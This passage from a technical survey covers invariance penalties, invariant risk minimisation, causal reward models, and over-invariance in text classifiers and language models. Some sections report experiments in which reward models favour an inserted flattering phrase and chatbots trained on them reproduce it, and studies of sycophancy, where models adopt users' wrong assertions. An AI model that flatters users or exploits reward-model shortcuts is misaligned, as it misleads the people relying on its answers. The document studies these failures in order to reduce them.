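The conditional penalty makes the comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

Training minimises cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times one of these penalties. They compare groups of different texts, whereas the earlier consistency penalties compare two versions of one text.

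Each training step estimates the penalty from its own batch, so the batch has to be large. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts. If $Y$ and $Z$ are balanced but agree in only 30% of texts, a batch of that size contains about 154 texts from each of the two rarer combinations, while a batch of 32 contains about five from each.

Both conditions have other names in fairness research. If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex, counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness, independence from $Z$ is called demographic parity, and independence within each label is called equalised odds. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains reward models under each of the three. Veitch and colleagues' result implies that counterfactual fairness entails one of the other two, and which one depends on how the data were generated.

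### When the two penalties conflict

Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are balanced and agree in 30% of texts. A perfect classifier outputs $Y$. Its output is the same for all texts with the same label, so the conditional penalty is zero. But it outputs 1 for 30% of the texts with $Z=1$ and 70% of those with $Z=0$, which violates the marginal condition.

A less accurate classifier has the same problem. If the label causes the text and a classifier that ignores $Z$ is right on a share $a$ of the texts with each label, its two rates differ by $0.4(2a-1)$. The difference is zero only at $a=0.5$, so this classifier can meet the marginal condition only by guessing. A classifier that uses $Z$ can meet it with 80% accuracy, but it has to detect $Z$ and get a fifth of the texts wrong so that it outputs 1 for half of the texts in each group. The marginal penalty can therefore train a classifier to depend on $Z$,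 which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

The conditional penalty can do similar damage where the marginal one is right. Suppose readers find a review helpful if it is clearly written or about a book. Every book review is positive, every other review is negative, and half of each kind are clear. A classifier that detects only clarity has the same output rate for positive and negative reviews, as it should. But among the helpful reviews, all the negative ones are clear, since nothing else could have made them helpful, while only half of the positive ones are. The conditional penalty therefore penalizes this classifier even though it ignores sentiment completely.

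### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues first added an artificial shortcut so they could make exact counterfactuals for testing. They cut clothing reviews to 20 tokens and attached one of two meaningless suffixes to every "the" and "and". The suffix agreed with the rating, high or low, in 30% of the training reviews. Reviewers write to explain their ratings, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory. When the model was trained with that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label of 1.4% of the test reviews. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough for good invariance greatly reduced accuracy.

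They then used sentiment as $Z$, measured by star rating. The label was helpfulness in one dataset, with about 58,000 training reviews, and whether the product carried the tag "Clothing" in the other, with about 158,000. A review's text causes its helpfulness label, whereas the product category helps cause the text. To test the classifiers, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable in both datasets. With the product tag as label, the marginal penalty made them less stable, as expected if the classifier was using sentiment to even out its rates.

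The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. The two agreed in 30% of training reviews, and this share rose in steps across the test sets. Ordinary classifiers lost accuracy quickly as it rose, and the one predicting helpfulness did worse than guessing once the share reached 80%. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

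These experiments stay close to the theory's assumptions. The researchers created the association in the helpfulness data by requiring different numbers of votes from positive and negative reviews. Swapping adjectives from a list is also a crude way to change sentiment.

In MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, annotators received a label and wrote a second sentence to fit it, and they often used words like "not" for contradictions. Veitch and colleagues let $Z$ record whether a negation word was present and measured accuracy in the worst of the six groups formed by three labels and two values of $Z$. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy markedly and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When $\lambda$ was too large, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

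### When the invariant classifier is the best one

A developer may know that the association between $Y$ and $Z$ will change but not how. Veitch and colleagues consider all populations that share the training data's causal structure and label proportions but differ in confounding or selection. When the label causes the text, the invariant classifier with the lowest training loss is the best invariant classifier in all these populations. When the text causes the label, this result requires the association to be purely spurious. If there is confounding, the confounder must also add to the effect of $X_Z^\perp$ without changing it.

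The best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier, invariant or not, if, in addition, the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label. This is because any classifier that gains by exploiting the association in one population loses by it in another where the association is reversed.

Without a purely spurious association, the result can fail badly. Suppose a certain phrase appears in every positive review of a comedy and in no other review, and the text contains no other evidence. Genre affects whether the phrase appears, so a classifier invariant to genre must ignore the phrase and give every review the same output. If half of the reviews are positive and half of those are about comedies, that classifier is right 50% of the time. A classifier that labels a review positive only when the phrase appears is right 75% of the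 time and never mislabels a review that contains the phrase.

### Why independence doesn't guarantee invariance

Both penalties enforce conditions that an invariant classifier must meet, but classifiers that are not invariant can meet them too. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an extreme example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. With a binary output and a binary $Z$, every text belongs to one of four types: the output is always 0, always 1, equal to $Z$, or the opposite of $Z$. Suppose half of the texts are of the third type and half of the fourth. The output is then 1 for half of the texts at either value of $Z$, so it is exactly independent of $Z$, yet changing $Z$ flips every prediction. If the texts are instead split evenly between the first two types, the observed data look identical, but changing $Z$ flips no predictions.

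Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the share of predictions that would stay the same if $Z$ changed. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier can be exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ is a property such as dialect, which may affect nearly every word, the only exactly invariant classifiers could be constant ones. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and the result concerns exact invariance, so it doesn't rule out useful classifiers that are nearly invariant. The first result is more troubling because it also covers approximate invariance.

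Negation is an example of the problem. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use a negated verb. A perfect sentiment classifier therefore meets both independence conditions with respect to negation, so both penalties are zero, even though inserting "not" correctly flips its prediction.

Negation is then uninformative, meaning that it doesn't predict the label on its own, but the label isn't invariant to it. Gardner and colleagues (2021) had argued that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. In Eisenstein's grammar, removing all such correlations requires that the dishes be unrelated to sentiment and that exactly half of the reviews with each label use negation. Balancing the dishes removes a real shortcut, but balancing negation would fill the dataset with phrases like "wasn't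 disappointing" just to stop "delicious" from predicting a good review. The penalties measure informativeness, so a developer has to know from another source that $Z$ is irrelevant.

Despite Fawkes and Evans's objection, the relevant condition still works as a test that classifiers can fail, because a classifier that violates it can't be invariant if the causal assumptions are right. Accuracy can supply the missing bound. If changing $Z$ preserves the label, a classifier whose prediction flips must be wrong on one of the two versions, so one that is 95% accurate on both can flip on at most 10% of texts. When the label causes the text and only the label links $Z$ to the rest of the text, accuracy within each combination of $Y$ and $Z$ estimates accuracy on the unseen versions. The worst-group accuracy on MNLI is therefore useful whatever the penalty's value.

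Veitch and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the theory assumes $X_Z^\perp$ has no other link to $Z$ in the data. If unhappy customers mostly write about boots, the penalties will also discourage the classifier from using the topic, even when it is relevant.

### Using several sources instead of a recorded property

Sometimes nobody has recorded the shortcut or even knows what it is, but its strength differs between the sources of the training data. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside their coloured digits, uses these differences. It builds on *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which relies on the fact that a variable's distribution given its direct causes stays the same as long as nobody intervenes on the variable itself.

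The method looks for a representation $\varphi$ of the text on which one and the same classifier $w$ is the best possible in every source $k$. If $R_k$ is the average loss in source $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{\varphi, w} \sum_k R_k(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_k(\bar w \circ \varphi) \;\text{ for all } k$$

Lopez-Paz illustrates this with a label, a cause of the label and an effect of the label, each a single number. In a source with scale $s$, the cause has variance $s^2$, the label is the cause plus noise of variance $s^2$, and the effect is the label plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting the label from the cause is 1 in every source. The best coefficient for predicting it from the effect is $2s^2/(2s^2+1)$, which is 0.67 at $s=1$ and 0.89 at $s=2$. No single coefficient on the effect is best in both sources, so the method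 rejects the effect and keeps the cause.

Solving the constrained problem is impractical, so researchers usually replace the constraint with a penalty. Let $\varphi$ output log-odds directly, and imagine multiplying them by a number $w$ that is fixed at 1. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to $w$:

$$\min_\varphi \sum_k \left[R_k(\varphi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_k(w\varphi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

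It is zero if making all the predictions a little more or less confident wouldn't reduce the loss in any source.

Suppose bullets agree with the "harmful" label in 70% of texts from one source and 90% from another, while wording gives the right label 75% of the time in both. The best single rule based on bullets predicts with 80% confidence, and its total loss across the two sources is 1.00. The wording rule's total is 1.12, so ordinary training selects the bullet rule. But the bullet rule is too confident in the first source and not confident enough in the second, so its loss has slopes of 0.139 and −0.139. At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty adds 3.84 to the bullet rule's total loss and nothing to the wording rule's.

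Grunenwald and colleagues applied the method to the inserted tokens described at the start. When the association was reversed, the method raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2% on helpfulness and from 41.7% to 79.8% on news topics. Across three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut, it raised accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points with the association reversed and lowered it by 2.2 to 11.7 points without reversal. On the biographies, where the association between gender and profession occurs naturally, it raised average accuracy after reversal from 43.4% to 78.8%.

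The results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ based on accuracy on reversed data, which a developer wouldn't have. Other values of $\lambda$ also worked well against shortcuts due to label-generated tokens or selection. But for shortcuts due to a confounder, ordinary training was more accurate in the tuning runs for all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main results.

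The method was also less effective against a shortcut that carries some meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A penalty weight of 10 reduced this drop to 14.6 points. A weight of 100 reduced it to 4.9 points, partly because opposite effects in the two classes cancelled out, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

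In these experiments the researchers made the shortcut stronger in some sources than in others. The method has performed poorly when the sources differ naturally. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark of real changes in data, on which the method had no consistent advantage over ordinary training, and a 2021 study that used MNLI's genres as sources and found little benefit. That study had better results with sources designed to differ in a known bias. The penalty can't detect a shortcut that is equally strong in every source.

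*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that invariant risk minimization can fail even when the sources differ. Several predictors may be invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss may do badly on a new source. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that invariant risk minimization can need a number of sources proportional to the number of spurious features. A developer whose five datasets contain hundreds of stylistic quirks would have far too few sources.

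The penalty has a further problem when the label causes the text and the frequency of each label differs between sources. Suppose certain wording is nine times as likely in a harmful message as in a harmless one. A message with this wording has a 90% chance of being harmful in a source where half of all messages are harmful, but a 32% chance where only 5% are. No single classifier is then best in both sources, and the penalty discourages using the wording even though it is good evidence. Guard models will often face this problem because the share of harmful messages varies between products.

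The penalties of Veitch and colleagues need only one source, but they also require a record of $Z$. The name of the source can't stand in for $Z$, because there may be good reason for a classifier to treat reviews from two websites differently, for example if one attracts better writers.

### Causal reward models

These penalties are attractive for reward models because it is hard to shorten a chatbot's response or remove its flattery without changing its quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides responses into bins by length, or by another recorded property, and penalises the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins. The unconditional version compares all responses across bins, while the conditional version makes separate comparisons for preferred and rejected responses.

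In one test, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. This ranking fits the theory of Veitch and colleagues, because the label determined where the phrase went.

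The measure may overstate the improvement. If a chatbot used the phrase in 95% of its answers, independently each time, only 8% of prompts would produce it in all 50 answers. A chatbot that scores 19.8% could therefore still flatter most users.

On sentiment datasets in which every positive review mentioned a chosen concept, such as food or music, neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was best on every dataset. For Yelp reviews without the concept, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy from 69% to 98%. For film reviews, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 74% to 61%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on film reviews to 88% but left more of the bias. Selecting reviews by label and concept should favour the conditional penalty, so the theory doesn't explain the film results.

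Wang and colleagues also applied the penalties to demographic terms. The overall discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. Such terms are fairly easy to swap, however, so Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) returned to matched pairs in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and trained a chatbot to answer both equally well where the difference is irrelevant to the request.

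Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that MMD penalties can force equal scores on groups of responses that differ in quality. They instead record how the two responses to a prompt compare, for example which is longer, and minimise the mutual information between that record and the reward model's preference. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero only if they are independent. A second network learns to predict the record from the reward model's internal activations, and training removes the information that makes this prediction possible.

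As stated, this objective has the same weakness as the marginal penalty. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, even a perfect reward model's preferences contain 0.08 nats of information about which response is longer, out of a possible 0.69, and training penalises the model for this. A measure that detects only some kinds of dependence can also miss real bias. *CoLD* (2025), which scores the individual steps of mathematical solutions, penalises the linear correlation between score and length. That correlation can be zero for a model that favours medium-length steps over both short and long ones.

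All of these penalties require the developer to name the shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by splitting a reward model's internal representation into two parts. The model computes its score from the "causal" part only. A second network is trained to predict human preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes the prediction possible. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

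One test of the method used an opening phrase that appeared in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, but at random in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while the model trained with the method lost 1.7. The stated mechanism doesn't explain the smaller loss. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so removing predictive information from the non-causal half pushes information about the phrase into the causal half, which determines the score. The training objective also compresses the causal half, which may discard the phrase. An earlier method that uses only compression lost 4.0 points in the same test.

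## When a classifier ignores too much

Adding "not" to "The film is worth seeing" turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A classifier that labels both sentences positive is over-invariant, meaning its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes or when someone adds relevant evidence.

This error does not increase a consistency penalty, which is computed only from texts that are supposed to have the same label. Suppose one classifier gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being positive, another gives both 0.95, and each scores every paraphrase exactly like its original. The penalty is zero for both. Only the ordinary classification loss differs between them, and the difference is small if the label depends on "not" in only a few training texts.

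Training with the penalty can cause the error even if every edited copy has the right label. A network that learns to react less when "watching" replaces "seeing" may also react less to other one-word changes, including an added "not".

### Fickle and obstinate errors

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen and colleagues gave the first full account of this trade-off for text, following similar work on images. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the predicted label of a text and $y(x)$ the correct one, and suppose the prediction for $x$ is correct. An edit that turns $x$ into $\tilde x$ exposes a fickle error if

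$$\hat y(\tilde x) \ne \hat y(x) \quad \text{although} \quad y(\tilde x) = y(x)$$

and an obstinate error if

$$\hat y(\tilde x) = \hat y(x) \quad \text{although} \quad y(\tilde x) \ne y(x)$$

One of their examples is a pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, which BERT classified as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed the prediction to "non-duplicate", which is a fickle error. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the prediction at "duplicate", with confidence rising to 97.6%, which is an obstinate error.

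Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the fact that distance between words doesn't always match difference in meaning. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences, so a network may place an antonym closer to the original word than some synonyms. If a synonym is at distance 0.4 and an antonym at 0.3, a classifier that gives the same output everywhere within 0.4 will ignore both substitutions.

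To test this, they trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random synonym substitutions. They then attacked the models with synonyms, where the attack succeeds if the prediction changes, and with a single antonym, where it succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The table gives the results for BERT on MNLI's sentence pairs and on a set of question pairs from the website Quora:

| Task | Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds | Accuracy |
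|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| | Adversarial | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |
| Quora | Ordinary | 21.2% | 44.9% | 90.8% |
| | Adversarial | 14.7% | 36.3% | 90.7% |
| | SAFER | 4.8% | 50.1% | 90.9% |
| | Balanced | 15.7% | 16.2% | 90.8% |

SAFER made BERT much less likely to change its prediction after an edit that preserves the label, but somewhat more likely to keep its prediction after an edit that changes the label. For RoBERTa on MNLI, the success rate of the antonym attack rose by 11 points. BERT's accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

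The trade-off does not always appear. Adversarial training, which uses copies found by an attack, reduced fickle errors less than SAFER did, but it did not make BERT more obstinate. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found the trade-off on Quora but no significant one on MNLI.

The antonym test also counts some correct predictions as errors. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't change that. A classifier that keeps its prediction is right, but the test counts this as a successful attack. Part of the rise under SAFER may therefore be an improvement.

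The balanced method in the table trains on a synonym copy $x_s$ and an antonym copy $x_a$ of each text. It adds a term to the classification loss:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the network's internal representations of two texts, and $m$ is a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. If the synonym copy is at distance 0.1 from the original and the antonym copy at 0.3, the added term is 0.8. The term falls as the synonym copy moves closer to the original or the antonym copy moves away. If the network represents all texts identically, the term is 1, so ignoring all differences between texts no longer minimises it.

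Balanced training cut obstinate errors sharply but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonym substitutions. The antonyms for training and testing came from the same dictionary, WordNet, so the results don't show whether the classifier would detect other changes of meaning, such as a different number or a swapped subject and object.

### Right and wrong hints

Language models that choose an answer from a list can become over-invariant to hints. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" may be wrong, and a developer can train the model to answer as if the hint were absent. But the user may also be right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four ways of doing this training:

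- BCT (bias-augmented consistency training) trains the model to give, on the prompt with the hint, the answer it gave without the hint.
- ACT (activation consistency training) pulls the model's internal activations towards those of the original model on the prompt without the hint.
- AttCT (attention consistency training) does the same for attention patterns, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones.
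- RMCT (rate-matching consistency training) uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024, on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The hint always came before the question and was right for 239 questions.

All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints. On test questions that the original Gemma answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint switched it to the hinted answer 49% of the time. After training, the rate was between 9% and 26%, depending on the method. For Llama, it fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%.

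Correct hints lost about as much influence. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, both before and after training, and gave it either a hint that named the correct answer or one that named another wrong answer. The table shows how often the model chose the hinted answer before and after training:

| Method | Gemma, correct hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, correct hint | Llama, wrong hint |
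|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% to 6% | 57% to 5% | 63% to 24% | 57% to 17% |
| ACT | 66% to 9% | 58% to 4% | 66% to 18% | 57% to 15% |
| AttCT | 66% to 12% | 59% to 8% | 66% to 21% | 56% to 17% |
| RMCT | 61% to 11% | 56% to 4% | 58% to 5% | 56% to 5% |

This test is harsh because the hint "I believe the answer is B" is worded the same whether or not B is right. A model that can't answer the question without the hint can't distinguish a correct hint from a wrong one.

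A fairer test checks whether the model keeps its own answer when that answer is right and takes the hint when its answer is wrong. Gupta and colleagues compared the drop in how often the model followed correct hints, on questions it got wrong by itself, with the drop for wrong hints, on questions it got right. They would have called a method selective if the drop for correct hints was at most half the drop for wrong hints. For seven of the eight combinations of model and method, it was 1.10 to 1.36 times as large. For BCT on Llama it was 3.55 times as large, because BCT barely reduced the following of wrong hints across all the positions tested.

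How much this matters depends on how often the hints are right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly by itself would reach 80% by following every hint from users who are right 80% of the time. In the training data here, only 20% of the hints were right, so ignoring them was sensible.

### Why ignoring the hint minimises the loss

Let $p_0(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ without a hint. BCT draws its training targets from this distribution, so for any hint $h$ the cross-entropy is lowest when the trained model satisfies

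$$f(a \mid q, h) = p_0(a \mid q)$$

This condition does not involve the correct answer. Even on the 239 training questions with a correct hint, the target differed from the hint 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. The losses of ACT and AttCT are zero when the activations or attention patterns match those without the hint, again regardless of whether the hint is correct.

RMCT samples many answers to each question. If $\hat p$ is the share that match the hint and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share that match it when the prompt has no hint, each answer earns the reward

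$$-(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer matches the hint and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time after "I believe the answer is B". Answering B then earns $-0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.15$, and any other answer earns $-0.5 \times (-0.7) = 0.35$. The rewards are the same if B is correct, so training pushes the model away from the right answer.

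Changing BCT's targets did not solve the problem. One variant used the correct labels to set the targets. It kept the model's own answer when that was right, replaced it with the correct answer when only the hint was right, and dropped the remaining questions. On Gemma, this variant reduced the influence of correct hints by 24 points instead of 38, but it also reduced the influence of wrong hints by less, 23 points instead of 30. Another variant, whose targets treated each hint as 80% reliable, also weakened both effects together.

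### Hints in new places

The training worked best when the hint was in the same position as in training. When the hint came before the question, the four methods reduced the rate at which the models followed wrong hints by 72% to 97%. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced that rate by less than 10% on both models. BCT reduced it by 18% on Gemma but made Llama follow wrong hints more often than before training.

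RMCT did better, removing 62% on Llama and 38% on Gemma. But Gemma had learned to favour D, choosing it for 54% of the test questions when they had no hint. A model that usually answers D will seem less affected by hints for the other letters, and the reduction was only 10% under a stricter count that allowed for this preference.

When Gupta and colleagues compared hints that had influenced the original model about equally, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect for hints before the answer options and 17% for hints after them. The greater initial strength of late hints therefore doesn't explain the difference.

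Training BCT with hints in four positions removed 93% of the effect of hints at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But the broader set of edits made the over-invariance worse. On Gemma, correct hints lost 67 points of influence, compared with 38 under ordinary BCT.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads through which hints influence the answer. In the trained models, replacing these heads' activations with those from the same prompt without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused. Training had evidently weakened the influence of hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

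Both models are small and gave one-letter answers without reasoning first, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason. But larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested frontier and open-weight models and found that models that accepted more wrong assertions also tended to accept more correct ones. The two rates also moved in the same direction when a system prompt warned against agreeing with the user.

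*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses the objection that a bare hint gives the model nothing to judge. It separates mere pressure from feedback that contains genuine evidence, a difference a careful model could detect. Training a model to resist pressure still often made it less willing to accept the evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and attempts to separate them brought only modest gains.

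### Matching a feature's real effect

Some features should have a limited influence on a classifier's prediction. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains the rating "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is negative, but it is useful evidence if the rest is ambiguous. They therefore argue that a feature's effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the correct label.

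Let $T$ be 1 if a text contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, let $X$ be the rest of the text, and let $g_0$ be the true probability of a positive label. The average effect of the feature is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_X\big[g_0(X,1) - g_0(X,0)\big]$$

A penalty can then pull the classifier's own effect towards $\tau$:

$$\lambda\,\big(f(X,1) - f(X,0) - \tau\big)^2$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive with the rating and 0.3 without it. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the penalty is only $0.01\lambda$. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the usual consistency penalty, which is $0.36\lambda$ here and pushes the two outputs together.

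The difficult part is estimating $\tau$. People who write "8/10" also write more praise, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way may credit the rating with an effect that belongs to the praise. Bansal and Sharma correct the estimate of such a classifier $g$ with its own errors:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[g(X_i,1) - g(X_i,0) + \alpha(X_i,T_i)\big(Y_i - g(X_i,T_i)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ is largest for texts in which the feature is unexpected. In a set of online comments, for example, the word "kill" got a weight below 2 in comments full of other violent language and above 6 in comments where it was more surprising. The latter comments provide more information about the effect of the word by itself.

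The standard weight is one divided by the probability that a text would contain the feature, so a text with a 1% probability gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma trained a network to produce the weights directly, but their method needs some texts that break the feature's usual correlation. On data with a known effect of 50 points, where 5% of the texts broke the correlation, the estimate using BERT was off by 1.5 points, compared with 17.4 without the correction. When only 1% of the texts broke it, the estimate using DistilBERT was off by 15.6 points.

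They trained the final classifier on edited copies instead of using the penalty. To make the copies, they added or removed the feature in each text and changed enough labels to produce the estimated effect. For example, if 60% of the reviews without a high rating are negative and $\tau$ is 0.3, they relabel half of those negative reviews as positive when they add the rating, which raises the positive share from 40% to 70%.

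These are the results for BERT on film reviews. The groups are the four combinations of positive or negative sentiment with the presence or absence of a high rating:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Average accuracy over the groups | Accuracy on negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Copies with the estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| Copies with zero effect | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |
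| Rating deleted from every text | 78.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |

Deleting the rating lowered overall accuracy by ten points, which supports the argument that the rating carries real information. But the rating predicted sentiment with 90% accuracy and the test data had the same association, so deleting it would lower accuracy less, or even raise it, where ratings are less reliable.

The evidence for using the estimated effect rather than zero is weaker. On film reviews, using zero gave the same overall accuracy and a better average over the groups. On two sets of comments, the estimated effect gave an overall accuracy less than one point higher. The zero-effect copies also did not make the classifier invariant, probably because each copy had only a tenth of an original's weight in training.

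A single average also fits the opening example poorly. "8/10" should matter a lot in an ambiguous review and very little in a scathing one, but the penalty pushes its effect towards the same size in every review. Changing labels at random has a similar flaw, because a scathing review with an added "8/10" is as likely to become "positive" as an ambiguous one.

### Invariance only where a detail is irrelevant

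The opposite approach is to decide case by case. Demir and colleagues labelled each of their 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the difference in race or gender should affect the response. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant (both prompts need the same response) | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
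| Dependent (the correct response differs) | 379 | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic (either approach is acceptable) | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

A chatbot's responses have no class label, so Demir and colleagues compare the scores a reward model gives them. But these scores are not directly comparable between prompts. The reward model scored an identical response about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman.

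Their solution is to score both sets of responses under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ responses to them, $r$ the reward model's score, and $s(y)$ the response with its demographic words swapped, so that "she" becomes "he". Training reduces

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\,r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}\,r\big(x,s(y')\big)\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\,r(x',y') - \mathbb{E}\,r\big(x',s(y)\big)\Big)^2$$

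while also increasing the ordinary reward.

Suppose prompt $x$ is about a female patient and $x'$ is about a male one. The reward model gives the responses to $x$ an average score of 8.0 and the responses to $x'$ an average of 8.5. The man's responses are then rewritten to be about a woman and scored under $x$. If the reward model just adds 0.5 to everything about men, the rewritten responses average 8.0 and the gap disappears. If they average 8.4, the man got better responses, and training reduces the remaining gap of 0.4. The objective can miss a difference in content that doesn't change the average score, such as recommending different careers to men and women in equally good prose.

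Demir and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the invariant pairs alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its responses more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. The same-prompt objective reached a similar reward and did best when three language models rated the responses on substance, tone, assumptions about the person's ability and unrequested remarks about their group. Bias still grew under this objective, but more slowly.

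A stricter objective that made the next-word probabilities similar under both prompts did well on benchmarks with fixed answers but poorly in open conversation. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, one model listed promoting gender inclusion among the main duties, but it didn't list this for a male executive.

The researchers then trained on invariant and dependent pairs together, applying the new objective only to the invariant ones. On dependent pairs, the judges' ratings fell during ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed near their starting level with the new objective. This is evidence that a model can learn to ignore a detail in some requests and use it in others.

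The new objective did less well on the benchmarks. On questions that call for treating groups differently, the model trained with it was less accurate than the ordinarily trained model, which suggests some over-invariance. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, both models had equally large gaps between groups. The judges' ratings are also noisy, with only fair agreement beyond chance.

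### What each remedy needs to know in advance

| Remedy | Knowledge needed | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced adversarial training | Which small edits change the label | Training separates texts that have the same label |
| Matching a feature's effect | Which features to examine, how to add or remove them, and whether the labels are sound | The classifier keeps a bias in the labels |
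| Selective invariance | Whether the difference matters in each pair | The model learns to ignore relevant details |

Balanced training is the easiest to set up when a dictionary of antonyms covers the important changes. Such a dictionary usually won't be enough for a guard model, because changing a request's target, quantity or purpose can make it harmful.

Training a classifier to match a feature's estimated effect relies on the annotators' judgements of how much that feature matters. In a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, Bansal and Sharma estimated an effect of 22 points for the word "gay" and 13 for "black". Matching those effects would preserve what is probably prejudice. They suggest setting the effect to zero in such cases, but someone still has to identify the cases.

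A developer may not need to judge every word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to separate words that convey the label from words that merely accompany it, such as "Spielberg" in favourable film reviews. It took estimates of each word's effect as input, worked with few labelled words, and could be applied to new subjects.

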